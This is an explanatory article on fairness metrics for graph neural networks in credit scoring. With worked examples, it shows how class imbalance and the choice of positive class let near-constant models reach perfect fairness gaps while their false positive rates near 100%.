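# Fairness and false positive rates in graph neural networks trained on imbalanced credit data

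## Credit scoring with graph neural networks

Lenders use credit scoring to estimate how likely a borrower is to repay. The statistical models they have used for decades mostly treat each applicant as a separate row in a table. A graph neural network (GNN) also uses links between borrowers, so one person's score depends partly on the records of others. Both kinds of model can treat groups differently, such as younger and older clients, so researchers have built fairness-aware GNNs trained to even out these differences. On the most used credit benchmark in this literature, several of these models reach near-perfect fairness scores by predicting that almost everyone will repay. They therefore wrongly predict repayment for almost every client who defaults, and the false positive rate approaches 100%.

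### What a lender predicts

A lender builds a scoring model from past borrowers known to have either repaid as agreed or defaulted. It fits a rule that turns each borrower's features (income, card balance, earlier late payments) into a score between 0 and 1. A threshold, often 0.5, then splits the scores into two predicted classes.

Defaults are usually rarer than repayments, because lenders refuse many of the applicants they expect to default and, at ordinary interest rates, would lose money if a large share of their loans failed. In the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed, American debt became at least 90 days late at a rate of 1.52% for mortgages, 3.00% for car loans and 6.97% for credit cards. The card rate fell slightly to 6.9% in the third quarter, according to *Credit card debt hits record high as Americans struggle with cost-of-living* (Bragg, 2026). These rates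 are shares of the money owed, not of borrowers. The imbalance can be steeper among firms. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DefaultGNN*, tracked several hundred thousand Korean firms a year from 2018 to 2023 and found that between 0.79% and 1.47% defaulted within the following year.

A model learns by reducing its total error over all past borrowers, and if 99 in 100 repaid, most of that total comes from them. *IG-DP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting model as one that favours the majority class and neglects the minority.

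### Graphs and message passing

A graph consists of nodes and edges that join pairs of nodes. In credit scoring, each node represents a borrower and carries that borrower's features. The adjacency matrix $A$ records the edges, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if borrowers $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise. A node's degree is the number of its edges.

Some graphs record real relations. Kim and colleagues linked firms that had invoiced each other, and Das, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Credit Risk Modeling with Graph Machine Learning*, cite earlier work that used supply chains and banking ties. For individual borrowers, *Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (2026) connects people to their instalment payments and card histories in a graph of more than 31 million nodes.

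Predicting whether each borrower will repay is then node classification, in which the model is given the classes of some nodes and has to predict the rest. The unlabelled nodes may be in the graph during training, with their features and edges visible and only their outcomes hidden.

A GNN does this by message passing. In each layer of the network, every node collects the current representations of its neighbours (lists of numbers, which at the start are simply the features), combines them with its own, and so arrives at a new representation. The graph convolutional network of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the standard example. For each node $i$, one layer computes

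$$h_i^{\text{new}} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in S_i} \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}}\Big).$$

Here $h_j$ is the row of numbers that represents node $j$ before the layer. The set $S_i$ contains every neighbour of $i$ (every $j$ with $A_{ij} = 1$) and $i$ itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. The size of this set, $\tilde{d}_i$, is the degree of $i$ plus one. Each layer has its own matrix of weights $W$, which training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ is nonlinear, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{\tilde{d}_i \tilde{d}_j}$ keeps nodes with many edges from dominating the sum.

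In a simple example, three borrowers form a chain, with A linked to B and B linked to C. Each borrower's only feature is their number of late payments, and both weight matrices equal 1.

| Borrower | Late payments | $\tilde{d}$ | After layer 1 | After layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2.45 | 2.04 |
| C | 6 | 2 | 3.00 | 2.50 |

In the first layer, B receives $6/\sqrt{3 \times 2} = 2.45$ from C and nothing from A. C keeps $6/2 = 3$ of its own value. A stays at zero because its only neighbour, B, had no late payments. In the second layer, A receives $2.45/\sqrt{6} = 1.00$ from B, all of which originated with C. A has never paid late and has no edge to C, yet C's record is now part of A's representation. If the trained weights turn a high value into a low repayment score, C's late payments will lower A's score. The three borrowers' values also move closer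 together, with the gap between the highest and lowest falling from 6 to 1.5 after two layers.

Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers. The second produces a number for each class, and the softmax function rescales these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the sum over the labelled nodes of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the true class. A borrower who repays adds 0.11 to that sum if the model assigned a 90% probability to repayment, and 2.30 if it assigned 10%.

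Other GNNs follow the same scheme but use different operations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Fair and Stable Graph Representation Learning* (Agarwal, Lakkaraju and Zitnik, 2021) describes GNNs in terms of three operations, which form a message between two linked nodes, aggregate the messages a node receives, and update the node's representation.

### Counting right and wrong predictions

An example with ten invented borrowers is enough to define the measures used in this literature. The positive class, coded 1, is repayment here, as in the Credit graph, although much scoring practice codes default as 1. The score is the model's predicted probability of repayment.

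| Borrower | Score | True outcome | Prediction at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | repaid | repay |
| 2 | 0.90 | repaid | repay |
| 3 | 0.85 | repaid | repay |
| 4 | 0.80 | repaid | repay |
| 5 | 0.70 | repaid | repay |
| 6 | 0.65 | repaid | repay |
| 7 | 0.55 | defaulted | repay |
| 8 | 0.45 | repaid | default |
| 9 | 0.40 | repaid | default |
| 10 | 0.30 | defaulted | default |

The confusion matrix sorts the ten by true and predicted class.

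| | Predicted to repay | Predicted to default |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid | 6 true positives (TP) | 2 false negatives (FN) |
| Defaulted | 1 false positive (FP) | 1 true negative (TN) |

All but one of the usual measures are ratios of these four counts. In the last column below, the scores are the same but the threshold is lowered to 0.2, so the model predicts repayment for all ten. This makes it a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same answer.

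| Measure | Definition | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 70% | 80% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 50% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 85.7% | 80% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 80% | 88.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 62.5% | 50% |
| AUC | see below | 87.5% | 87.5% |

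Accuracy and F1 both rise when the model predicts that every borrower will repay. Accuracy rises to 80% because eight of the ten borrowers repaid. F1 combines precision with the true positive rate and does not count true negatives, so losing the only correctly identified defaulter by itself lowers F1 very little. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the true positive rate and the true negative rate (1 − FPR), gives the two defaulters as much weight as the eight repayers. It falls to 50%, the value for any constant classifier.

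AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random positive case has a higher score than a random negative one. Eight repayers and two defaulters make 16 pairs. Borrower 10 scores below all eight repayers and borrower 7 scores below six of them, so the AUC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Moving the threshold doesn't change the AUC because the scores stay the same. A model with a good AUC ranks borrowers well, but it can still approve every defaulter if the threshold is too low.

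A model can also have a high AUC and a low F1. Wang and colleagues used a graph of 1,210,092 users who paid on time and 15,509 who did not, where an edge means one user named the other as an emergency contact. Their best model reached an AUC of 0.868 but an F1 of only 0.143. The F1 must treat default as the positive class, because if paying on time were the positive class, predicting it for everyone would score above 0.99. Predicting default for everyone would score 0.025, so the model had learned a good deal. But if it caught half of the defaulters at that F1, about 11 of every 12 people it flagged would have been paying on time.

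### From two tables to two graphs

Most fairness research on credit GNNs uses graphs whose connections no lender or borrower recorded. Agarwal and colleagues built these graphs from two existing tables. One covers 1,000 clients of a German bank, labeled as good or bad credit risks. The other covers 30,000 Taiwanese credit card holders, and the task is to predict whether they will default on an upcoming payment.

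The method is to link clients whose features resemble each other. Agarwal and colleagues name the Minkowski distance as their measure, a family of distances that includes the ordinary straight-line one. The formula they print has "min" where the distance should stand, so the sensible reading is

$$\text{similarity}(u,v) = \frac{1}{1 + d(x_u, x_v)},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two clients' feature lists. Identical clients have similarity 1, and the value sinks towards 0 as they grow apart. Two clients get an edge if their similarity reaches a set fraction of the maximum: 80% in the German graph, 70% in the Credit graph. If the maximum were 0.5, which corresponds to a distance of 1, the 80% rule would join clients up to a distance of 1.5 and the 70% rule up to 1.86.

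| | German graph | Credit graph |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Edges | 22,242 | 1,436,858 |
| Features per node | 27 | 13 |
| Average degree | 44.5 | 95.8 |
| Sensitive attribute | gender | age (25 or under / over 25) |

The sensitive attribute defines the groups that a fairness measure compares. In the Credit graph, the number of neighbours per card holder (the degree) has a standard deviation of 85.9, so some card holders have hundreds of neighbours and others have very few.

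In the Credit graph, 78% of clients repay. Some real portfolios are far more imbalanced, with 99% repaying, but 78% is enough to reproduce the odd result from the ten-borrower example. Agarwal and colleagues trained five ordinary GNNs on this graph and reported F1 scores between 82.0% and 82.8%, with AUCs between 73% and 75%. A classifier that predicted repayment for every client would have an F1 of $2 \times 0.78 / (2 \times 0.78 + 0.22)$, or 87.6%, higher than any of the five.

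### How links carry group membership

Deleting the age column does not stop a model from picking up age, because other features may reveal it, and in a GNN a node's neighbours may too. Building on earlier work by Dai and Wang, Agarwal and colleagues explain how this happens in social networks. People of the same race or age tend to connect with each other, and message passing makes linked nodes more alike, so members of a group end up with similar representations and then similar predictions. Links in a similarity graph form differently, but they can have the same effect wherever financial habits differ by group. These habits do seem to differ by age. Bragg notes that in the American figures for the third quarter of 2026, borrowers under 30 had the highest rate of card debt newly becoming 90 days overdue.

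Averaging a feature over a person's neighbours can reveal their group more reliably than the person's own value does. If the feature's average differs between two groups by $\delta$, and a fraction $h$ of everyone's neighbours belong to their own group, the neighbourhood average differs between the groups by $(2h-1)\delta$. With $n$ neighbours whose values vary independently, the noise in that average is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the feature's standard deviation within each group. If $\delta = 0.2s$, the feature alone identifies a person's group 54% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With $h = 0.8$ and 96 neighbours, about the average in the Credit graph, the neighbourhood average identifies it 72% of the time, because averaging removes most of the individual variation but keeps most of the group difference. The true gain is probably smaller in a similarity graph, where neighbours resemble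 each other and their values are therefore not independent. If $h$ is one half, the neighbourhood average does not help identify a person's group.

Agarwal and colleagues flipped a client's recorded age group, left everything else unchanged, and counted how often the prediction changed. For a plain graph convolutional network on the Credit graph, it changed for 2.0% of clients. Yet the share of clients whom the same network predicted to be positive differed by 10.8 percentage points between the two age groups. Because the client's neighbours and other features stay the same, the test cannot detect effects of age that reach the prediction through them. Part of the 10.8-point gap may also reflect a real difference in how often the two groups repay.

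## Which class is positive, and what a false positive costs

In the ten-borrower example, repayment was the positive class, so the one false positive was borrower 7, who defaulted after the model had predicted repayment. If the lender makes default the positive class instead, the model's scores and predictions stay the same, but borrower 7 becomes a false negative and the false positives are borrowers 8 and 9, who repaid although the model predicted default. A false positive is an approved defaulter in the first case and a refused good borrower in the second. A false positive rate near 100% can therefore mean that the lender approves almost everyone or that it refuses almost everyone, depending on which class is positive.

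### Two conventions

Credit-risk modellers usually treat default as positive because it is the event they want to detect. The Taiwanese card data behind the Credit graph originally followed this convention, with default coded as 1 and its absence as 0 in the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016). Later users of the data have mostly kept that coding. The fairness toolkit Fairlearn loads it with a target that records whether the client defaulted, and *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes it as approximately 22% positive. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public credit datasets, uses default, bankruptcy or a similar bad outcome as the label for its tables.

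Fairness researchers often treat the favourable outcome as positive because they want to know whether two groups have the same chance of receiving a benefit such as a loan. AIF360, another fairness toolkit, sets good credit as the favourable class in the German bank data.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) uses both conventions in its list of positive-to-negative ratios for 13 datasets. The ratio for the German data is 2.33 to 1, so 70% of clients are positive and positive means good credit. For the Taiwanese data it is 1 to 3.52, so 22.1% are positive and positive means default. Comparing false positive rates across those two rows would mean comparing bad risks approved in Germany with good clients refused in Taiwan.

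### From one coding to the other

Switching which class is coded as positive swaps true positives with true negatives, and false positives with false negatives. The table below translates the rates between the two codings and gives their values for the ten borrowers at the 0.5 threshold. The false negative rate (FNR) is 1 − TPR, and the true negative rate (TNR) is 1 − FPR.

| Quantity | Name if repayment is positive | Name if default is positive | Ten borrowers |
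|---|---|---|---|
| Share of repayers predicted to repay | TPR | TNR | 75% |
| Share of repayers predicted to default | FNR | FPR | 25% |
| Share of defaulters predicted to repay | FPR | FNR | 50% |
| Share of defaulters predicted to default | TNR | TPR | 50% |
| Share of predicted repayers who repay | precision | negative predictive value | 85.7% |
| Share of predicted defaulters who default | negative predictive value | precision | 33.3% |
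| Share of all borrowers who repay | base rate | 1 − base rate | 80% |

Swapping the positive class doesn't change accuracy, because accuracy counts correct predictions of both kinds. Balanced accuracy also stays the same, because the TPR and TNR only swap values. AUC doesn't change either, as long as the score is reversed along with the label. A borrower with a repayment score of 0.95 then has a default score of 0.05, and every pair the model ranked correctly before is still in the right order. The threshold has to be reversed too, because predicting repayment above 0.2 is the same rule as predicting default above 0.8.

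F1 changes, often by a lot, when the positive class is switched, because it leaves out true negatives and the two codings have different true negatives. At the 0.5 threshold, the F1 for the ten borrowers is 80% with repayment as positive. With default as positive, there is one true positive, two false positives and one false negative, so the F1 is 40%. For the constant classifier that predicts repayment for all ten, the F1 is 88.9% under the first coding and zero under the second.

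### Who bears each error

| What the borrower does | What the model predicts | Repayment positive | Default positive | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repays | Default | false negative | false positive | Mainly the borrower, who is refused credit; the lender loses the interest |
| Defaults | Repayment | false positive | false negative | Mainly the lender, who loses money it lent; the borrower has a debt they cannot repay |

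A lender eventually finds out which approved borrowers defaulted. It usually doesn't learn whether someone it refused would have repaid, so wrongful refusals are harder to count than bad approvals.

The effects of a false positive can also last. Ustun, Spangher and Liu argue in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018) that a person whom a model refuses should be able to change the decision by changing the model's inputs, because otherwise the refusal will stand for as long as the lender uses the model. They tested this on a version of the Taiwanese card data that they had processed, from which Agarwal and colleagues later built the Credit graph. The 2018 paper treats eight of the 17 features as changeable, including recent payments and spending, and the other nine as fixed: age, marital status and the record of overdue payments. A client whom the model wrongly expects to default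 because of old late payments cannot change that record, and can only try to make up for it through the other features.

"Approved" and "refused" are loose terms for the Credit graph because the people in it already held cards. A bank that acted on the predictions would more plausibly lower a credit limit than turn away an applicant. Each error still harms the same party as it would with applicants. The relative size of a lender's losses from the two errors affects where it should set its threshold, and so how many false positives it should accept.

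### The coding of the Credit graph

In *FairGSE*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the false positive rates of several fairness-aware GNNs on the Credit graph. One of these models, FairSIN, had a rate of 99.76%, from which they concluded that "it classifies nearly all customers as credit card defaulters". The sentence also appears in the conference version, published in March 2026.

Positive means repayment in this graph, the reverse of the original UCI coding. In their summary of the dataset, Ye and colleagues put the share of positive labels at 0.78, which matches repayment because only about 22% of the clients in the source data defaulted. FairSIN therefore predicts that nearly everyone will repay. The conclusion does not follow, because it depends on default being the positive class.

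Other parts of the same paper fit this reading. A few lines after the sentence about defaulters, it warns that models with high false positive rates tend to judge users with poor credit to be reliable. It also calls the share of a group predicted positive the group's acceptance rate, which would be an odd name for the share predicted to default. The sentence about defaulters looks like a slip, and an easy one to make. In the appendix to the preprint, Ye and colleagues describe the task as predicting whether a user will default. Agarwal and colleagues do the same on their project page, where they call the benchmark the "Credit defaulter graph". Neither description shows which class is coded as positive, because a model that predicts who will default also predicts who will repay.

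FairSIN's accuracy rules out the possibility that the 0.78 is itself the mistake. Ye and colleagues tested on a quarter of the nodes, or 7,500 clients. If the default rate there matched the rate in the whole dataset, about 5,841 of them repaid and 1,659 defaulted. With default as the positive class, a false positive rate of 99.76% would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 5,827 of the repayers. Its accuracy could then be no higher than 22.3%, but the reported accuracy is 77.88%. With repayment as the positive class, the same rate means that the model missed about 1,655 of the 1,659 defaulters, which is compatible with the reported accuracy.

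### The F1 of a constant classifier

F1 provides a second check. Suppose a share $p$ of all cases is positive and a model predicts positive for everyone. As shares of all cases, the true positives are $p$, the false positives are $1-p$, and there are no false negatives. So

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{2p + (1-p)} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

A classifier that predicts the positive class for every client has an accuracy of $p$, the share of positives. Le Quy and colleagues give a ratio of 3.52 repayers to each defaulter in the Taiwanese data, so repayers make up 3.52/4.52, or 77.88%, of clients. With repayment as positive, a classifier that predicted repayment for every client would have an accuracy of 77.88% and an F1 of 87.56%. Ye and colleagues report these same figures for FairSIN. With default as positive, a classifier that predicted default for every client would have an accuracy of 22.12% and an F1 of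 36.2%.

The match on both figures is hard to put down to chance, because accuracy and F1 together determine how many of a model's correct predictions were positive. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $t$ the share of all cases that are true positives. The false positives and false negatives together make up $1-a$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + 1 - a}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t = \frac{F_1\,(1-a)}{2\,(1-F_1)}.$$

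The true negatives are the rest of the correct predictions, $a - t$. Dividing them by the share of negative cases gives the true negative rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives the false positive rate:

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \frac{a-t}{1-p}.$$

If $F_1$ equals $2a/(1+a)$, then $t = a$. Every correct prediction was positive, and the model did not recognise a single negative case.

The formula also works well on a model that is not constant, the ordinary graph convolutional network from the same comparison, which had an accuracy of 75.71% and an F1 of 83.97%. The formula gives true positives of 63.6% of all clients and true negatives of 12.1%, so the false positive rate is about 45%. Ye and colleagues measured 45.96%, a small difference that one would expect from rounding and from averaging over several runs. The 63.6% alone also confirms which class is coded as positive, since true positives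 could not make up 63.6% of clients if the positive class contained only 22% of them.

The formula is most useful for papers that report accuracy and F1 but omit the false positive rate. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* (2026) gives results for FairGNN, an earlier fairness-aware model, on the German graph. Its accuracy was 71.20% and its F1 was 83.18%, which equals $2a/(1+a)$ to two decimal places, so FairGNN apparently recognised none of the bad credit risks. Its AUC of 50% is consistent with this, as are the equal shares of men and women it predicted to be positive. However, the true positive rates of men and women differed by 6.40 percentage points, whereas a classifier that labels everyone positive has a true positive rate of 100% in both groups. Either FairGNN did not label quite everyone positive or one of the reported figures is wrong, so the evidence is weaker than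 for FairSIN on the Credit graph, where the false positive rate was measured directly.

### The same predictions with default as positive

The next table restates the results of the ordinary graph convolutional network (GCN) and FairSIN on the Credit graph, with default as the positive class. The accuracy and the false positive rate and F1 in the repayment columns are as reported. The other figures are calculated from these and the 22.12% default rate.

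| Measure | GCN, repayment positive | GCN, default positive | FairSIN, repayment positive | FairSIN, default positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7% | 75.7% | 77.9% | 77.9% |
| True positive rate | 81.9% | 54.0% | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| False positive rate | 46.0% | 18.1% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
| F1 | 84.0% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 0.5% |

FairSIN misses almost every default. With repayment as the positive class, it still has the better accuracy and F1, and only its high false positive rate shows the problem. With default as the positive class, its false positive rate looks nearly perfect, but its true positive rate and F1 are close to zero.

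The high false positive rates on this benchmark therefore come from a rare negative class. A model that gives everyone the same answer makes the fewest errors by predicting the common class. On the Credit graph, that class is repayment, which is coded as positive, so such a model turns every defaulter into a false positive. In a dataset where default is positive and rare, the same drift towards the common class would push the false positive rate down to zero. A rate near 100% there would require a model that predicted default for everyone, which would misclassify 78% of clients in the Taiwanese data.

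A lender that codes default as 1 can't tell from accuracy and the false positive rate whether its model misses defaulters. If 1% of its borrowers default and the model approves every borrower, the accuracy is 99% and the false positive rate is zero. The lender would also have to check the share of defaulters the model caught, which is zero in this case.

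## What statistical parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds measure

FairSIN predicted repayment for almost every client in the Credit graph and still had near-perfect fairness scores. Each score is the difference between younger and older clients in a rate taken from the confusion matrix. The difference is zero whenever the two groups have the same rate, whether that rate is 5% or 100%.

The table lists the criteria that matter here, with repayment as the positive class.

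| Criterion | Rate that must match between groups | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of all clients predicted to repay | ΔSP |
| Equal opportunity | Share of repayers predicted to repay (TPR) | ΔEO |
| Predictive equality | Share of defaulters predicted to repay (FPR) | FPR gap |
| Equalised odds | Both TPR and FPR | The larger of the two gaps, or their sum |

### Statistical parity

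Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, requires a model to give both groups the positive prediction equally often. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, define it with a tolerance: the two groups' distributions over outcomes may differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation distance. When there are only two outcomes, that distance is simply the difference in the share predicted positive. Let $\hat{y}$ be the predicted class, $s$ the group (0 or 1) and $q_s = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s)$ the share of group $s$ predicted positive. The gap is then

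$$\Delta_{SP} = |q_0 - q_1|.$$

Statistical parity reflects the moral idea that membership of a group should not change a person's chance of receiving a benefit. It applies to the predictions themselves, so it also detects disparities that arise when a model infers age from other features or from a client's neighbours. A lender can check it without knowing who would have repaid, which it never learns for the people it refuses. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, give this as a reason for its wide use, for example in the discrimination assessment framework of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

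Dwork and colleagues did not think parity was enough. A firm could satisfy it by choosing unqualified people from one group, then use their poor results to justify future discrimination. Their principle was that similar people should have similar chances of each outcome, and they used a loan advertisement to show how parity can conflict with it. In simplified form, everyone in a small minority has a low credit score, while most of the majority has a high one. Parity requires the minority to see the better offer as often as the majority does on average. The similarity principle requires low scorers in the majority to see it as often as the minority does. Both conditions can hold only if high scorers also see it at that rate, which gives everyone the same chance. Dwork and colleagues called such solutions trivial because they are fair but of no use to the advertiser.

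### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) made two objections to statistical parity. It allows a lender to accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect model whenever the groups' base rates differ. If 80% of one group and 60% of the other repay, a model that predicted every outcome correctly would have a ΔSP of 20 percentage points.

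Their alternative, equalised odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the group once the true outcome $y$ is known. For two classes this means

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, s=0) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, s=1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

Equalised odds requires the groups to have equal true positive rates ($y=1$) and equal false positive rates ($y=0$). A perfect model always meets this requirement, but a model that is accurate only for the larger group does not, so the lender has a reason to collect better information about the smaller group. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker.

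Equal opportunity keeps only the $y=1$ half, and its gap is

$$\Delta_{EO} = |\text{TPR}_0 - \text{TPR}_1|,$$

where $\text{TPR}_0$ and $\text{TPR}_1$ are the true positive rates of the two groups.

Equal opportunity is based on the idea that people who would repay a loan deserve the same chance of getting one, whichever group they belong to. Hardt and colleagues deliberately set no requirement for people who would default. They offered equal opportunity as a weaker condition than equalised odds, one that usually costs the lender less.

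Equal opportunity covers only one class, so ΔEO depends on which class is coded as positive. If a researcher recodes default as 1, ΔSP stays the same and equalised odds still requires the same two equalities. But ΔEO now compares the shares of defaulters whom the model correctly identifies, and that difference equals the FPR gap under the old coding. Two papers can therefore report ΔEO for the same model on the same Taiwanese clients, with one value covering those who repaid and the other covering those who defaulted.

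### Two zero gaps with unequal false positive rates

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 clients in each of two groups. In group A, 80% repay, and in group B, 60% do. The model predicts repayment for 90% of the repayers in each group and for 80% of all clients in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers | 800 | 600 |
| Defaulters | 200 | 400 |
| Repayers predicted to repay | 720 | 540 |
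| Defaulters predicted to repay | 80 | 260 |
| Share predicted to repay | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 65% |

ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero. To reach 800 positive predictions in group B, the model has to include 260 defaulters along with 540 repayers. If the lender approves everyone predicted to repay, 10% of its loans to group A and 32.5% of its loans to group B will default. Recoding default as the positive class would raise ΔEO from zero to 25 points without changing any predictions.

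Bargh and colleagues give a similar example for mortgages, in which far fewer people repay on time. Only a third of experienced workers and a tenth of young ones do so. The model approves 30% of each group, including 70% of the repayers in each, but its false positive rate is 10% for experienced workers and 25.6% for young ones. Bargh and colleagues describe this difference as favouritism towards the young. That is true in the sense that a larger share of young defaulters get a loan, but those borrowers then have a debt they cannot repay.

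Lowering group B's false positive rate to 40% would satisfy equalised odds, but the share predicted to repay would fall to 70%. This conflict is general. For a group with base rate $p$, the share predicted positive is

$$q = p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}.$$

If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

$$q_0 - q_1 = (p_0 - p_1)(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}).$$

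Bargh and colleagues conclude that a model can satisfy both equalised odds and statistical parity only if the groups' base rates are equal or the model's true positive rate equals its false positive rate. In the second case, the model approves defaulters at the same rate as repayers, so its predictions contain no information about who will repay.

### What graph papers report

Most papers on fair graph neural networks report only ΔSP and ΔEO. *Grad2Fair* (2026) describes these two gaps as the common way to measure group fairness in GNNs. *FairGC* (2026) and *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) both use them, and *Subgraph Filtering* also reports accuracy. None of the three measures, ΔSP, ΔEO or accuracy, would reveal the difference between groups A and B in the example above.

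Papers use the abbreviation EO for both equalised odds and equal opportunity, so a reader has to check the formula to know whether a paper compared false positive rates. In *FairDrop* (2021), a method that removes edges from a graph to make predictions fairer, EO stands for equalised odds, and the reported value is the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. The survey *Fairness in Graph Mining* (2022) also defines equality of odds with both rates. In *FairGC* and *Subgraph Filtering*, EO stands for equal opportunity and covers only the true positive rate. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* uses the name "equal odds".

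*Comparing Methods for Bias Mitigation in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) is an exception because it reports false positive rates for each group alongside statistical parity, equal opportunity and accuracy. It uses the difference between the groups' rates to assess fairness, however high the rates are, and the rates themselves to assess how well the model performs.

### Why equalised odds does not limit false positives

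Adding the FPR gap to ΔSP and ΔEO would expose the model in the two-group example, but not a constant classifier. If a model predicts repayment for everyone, all three rates are 100% in both groups, so all three gaps are zero. The gaps are also zero if a model predicts default for everyone, which makes every rate 0%, or if it predicts repayment for a random 37% of clients. Equalised odds is therefore compatible with any overall false positive rate from 0% to 100%.

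Hardt and colleagues pointed out that a constant prediction trivially satisfies equalised odds, so they looked for the model with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it. A fairness gap alone was never meant to show that a model works. Ye and colleagues make the same observation about ΔSP and ΔEO in graph models.

It also happens in practice, and not only with graphs. *An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (Giang, Doan and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary and fairness-aware models on five tabular credit datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Several of the fairness-aware models used LFR (learning fair representations), which re-encodes the data to hide the sensitive attribute before an ordinary classifier sees it. Three of these had a balanced accuracy of exactly 50% and no gap between the sexes in approval rate, TPR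 or FPR. The last two columns below follow from the paper's other results.

| Dataset | Classifier after LFR | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | ΔSP, ΔEO and FPR gap | Prediction for everyone | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | Nearest neighbours | 55.9% | 50% | 0 | Rejected | 0% |
| Credit scoring | Neural network | 91.3% | 50% | 0 | Good credit | 100% |
| German credit | Neural network | 69.7% | 50% | 0 | Good credit | 100% |

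One of these models would refuse every applicant and the other two would accept every applicant, but their scores on the three criteria are identical. AdaFair, a fairness-aware boosting method, also had a balanced accuracy of 50% and zero gaps on a fourth dataset, PAKDD, but its balanced accuracy was 99.3% on the Credit scoring data from a Central Asian fintech company. Whether a method gives every applicant the same answer evidently depends on the data as well as the method.

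### Sampling error when one class is rare

Researchers estimate every gap from a test set, and the estimate can be poor if a group has few members of the relevant class. Suppose a group has ten positive cases in the test set and the model recognises six. The estimated TPR is 0.6, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.15.$$

If the other group also has ten positive cases, the standard error of the difference is about 0.22. Because ΔEO is an absolute value, errors in opposite directions don't cancel out when researchers average it over several test sets. If both groups have a true TPR of 0.6, with ten positive cases each, the average ΔEO would be about 17 points, and the gap would be exactly zero in 18% of test sets. With 1,000 positive cases per group, the average gap would fall to under 2 points.

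A constant classifier's TPR has no sampling error. If it predicts everyone positive, its TPR is 100% in every sample, so its ΔEO is always zero. The error is also small for a nearly constant model. With ten positive cases and a true TPR of 99%, the standard error is only about 3 percentage points. On a small test set, chance will therefore usually produce some gap for a model that distinguishes between applicants, but not for one that predicts nearly everyone positive.

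Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside by assuming that the groups and outcomes are "reasonably well balanced", but credit data often aren't. When repayment is the positive outcome, the FPR is calculated only from defaulters, who are scarce, so the FPR gap is less reliable than the true positive rate gap. Giang and colleagues tested their models on 300 German clients, about 91 of whom were bad risks. Even if those 91 were evenly split between men and women, the FPR gap would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a model with an FPR near 50%. The gaps they report for two ordinary models, 3.6 points for a neural network and 16.5 for a decision tree, are both less than two standard errors from zero.

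### Studies of fairness metrics under imbalance

In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) studied how fairness measures behave independently of any particular model. They generated all 553,270,671 ways to distribute 56 people across the confusion matrices of two groups, each with four cells. They then calculated six fairness measures for each combination and grouped the results by the share of positive cases, from 1 in 28 to 27 in 28.

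The distribution of statistical parity values changed with imbalance, but the measure kept a wide range of possible values and a steady chance of indicating perfect fairness. Equal opportunity was more likely to indicate perfect fairness when there were few positive cases, as was the FPR gap when there were few negative cases. If each group has only one member of the rare class, each group's rate can only be 0% or 100%, so the gap between the groups can only be 0 or 100 percentage points. If a group has no members of that class, the gap is undefined.

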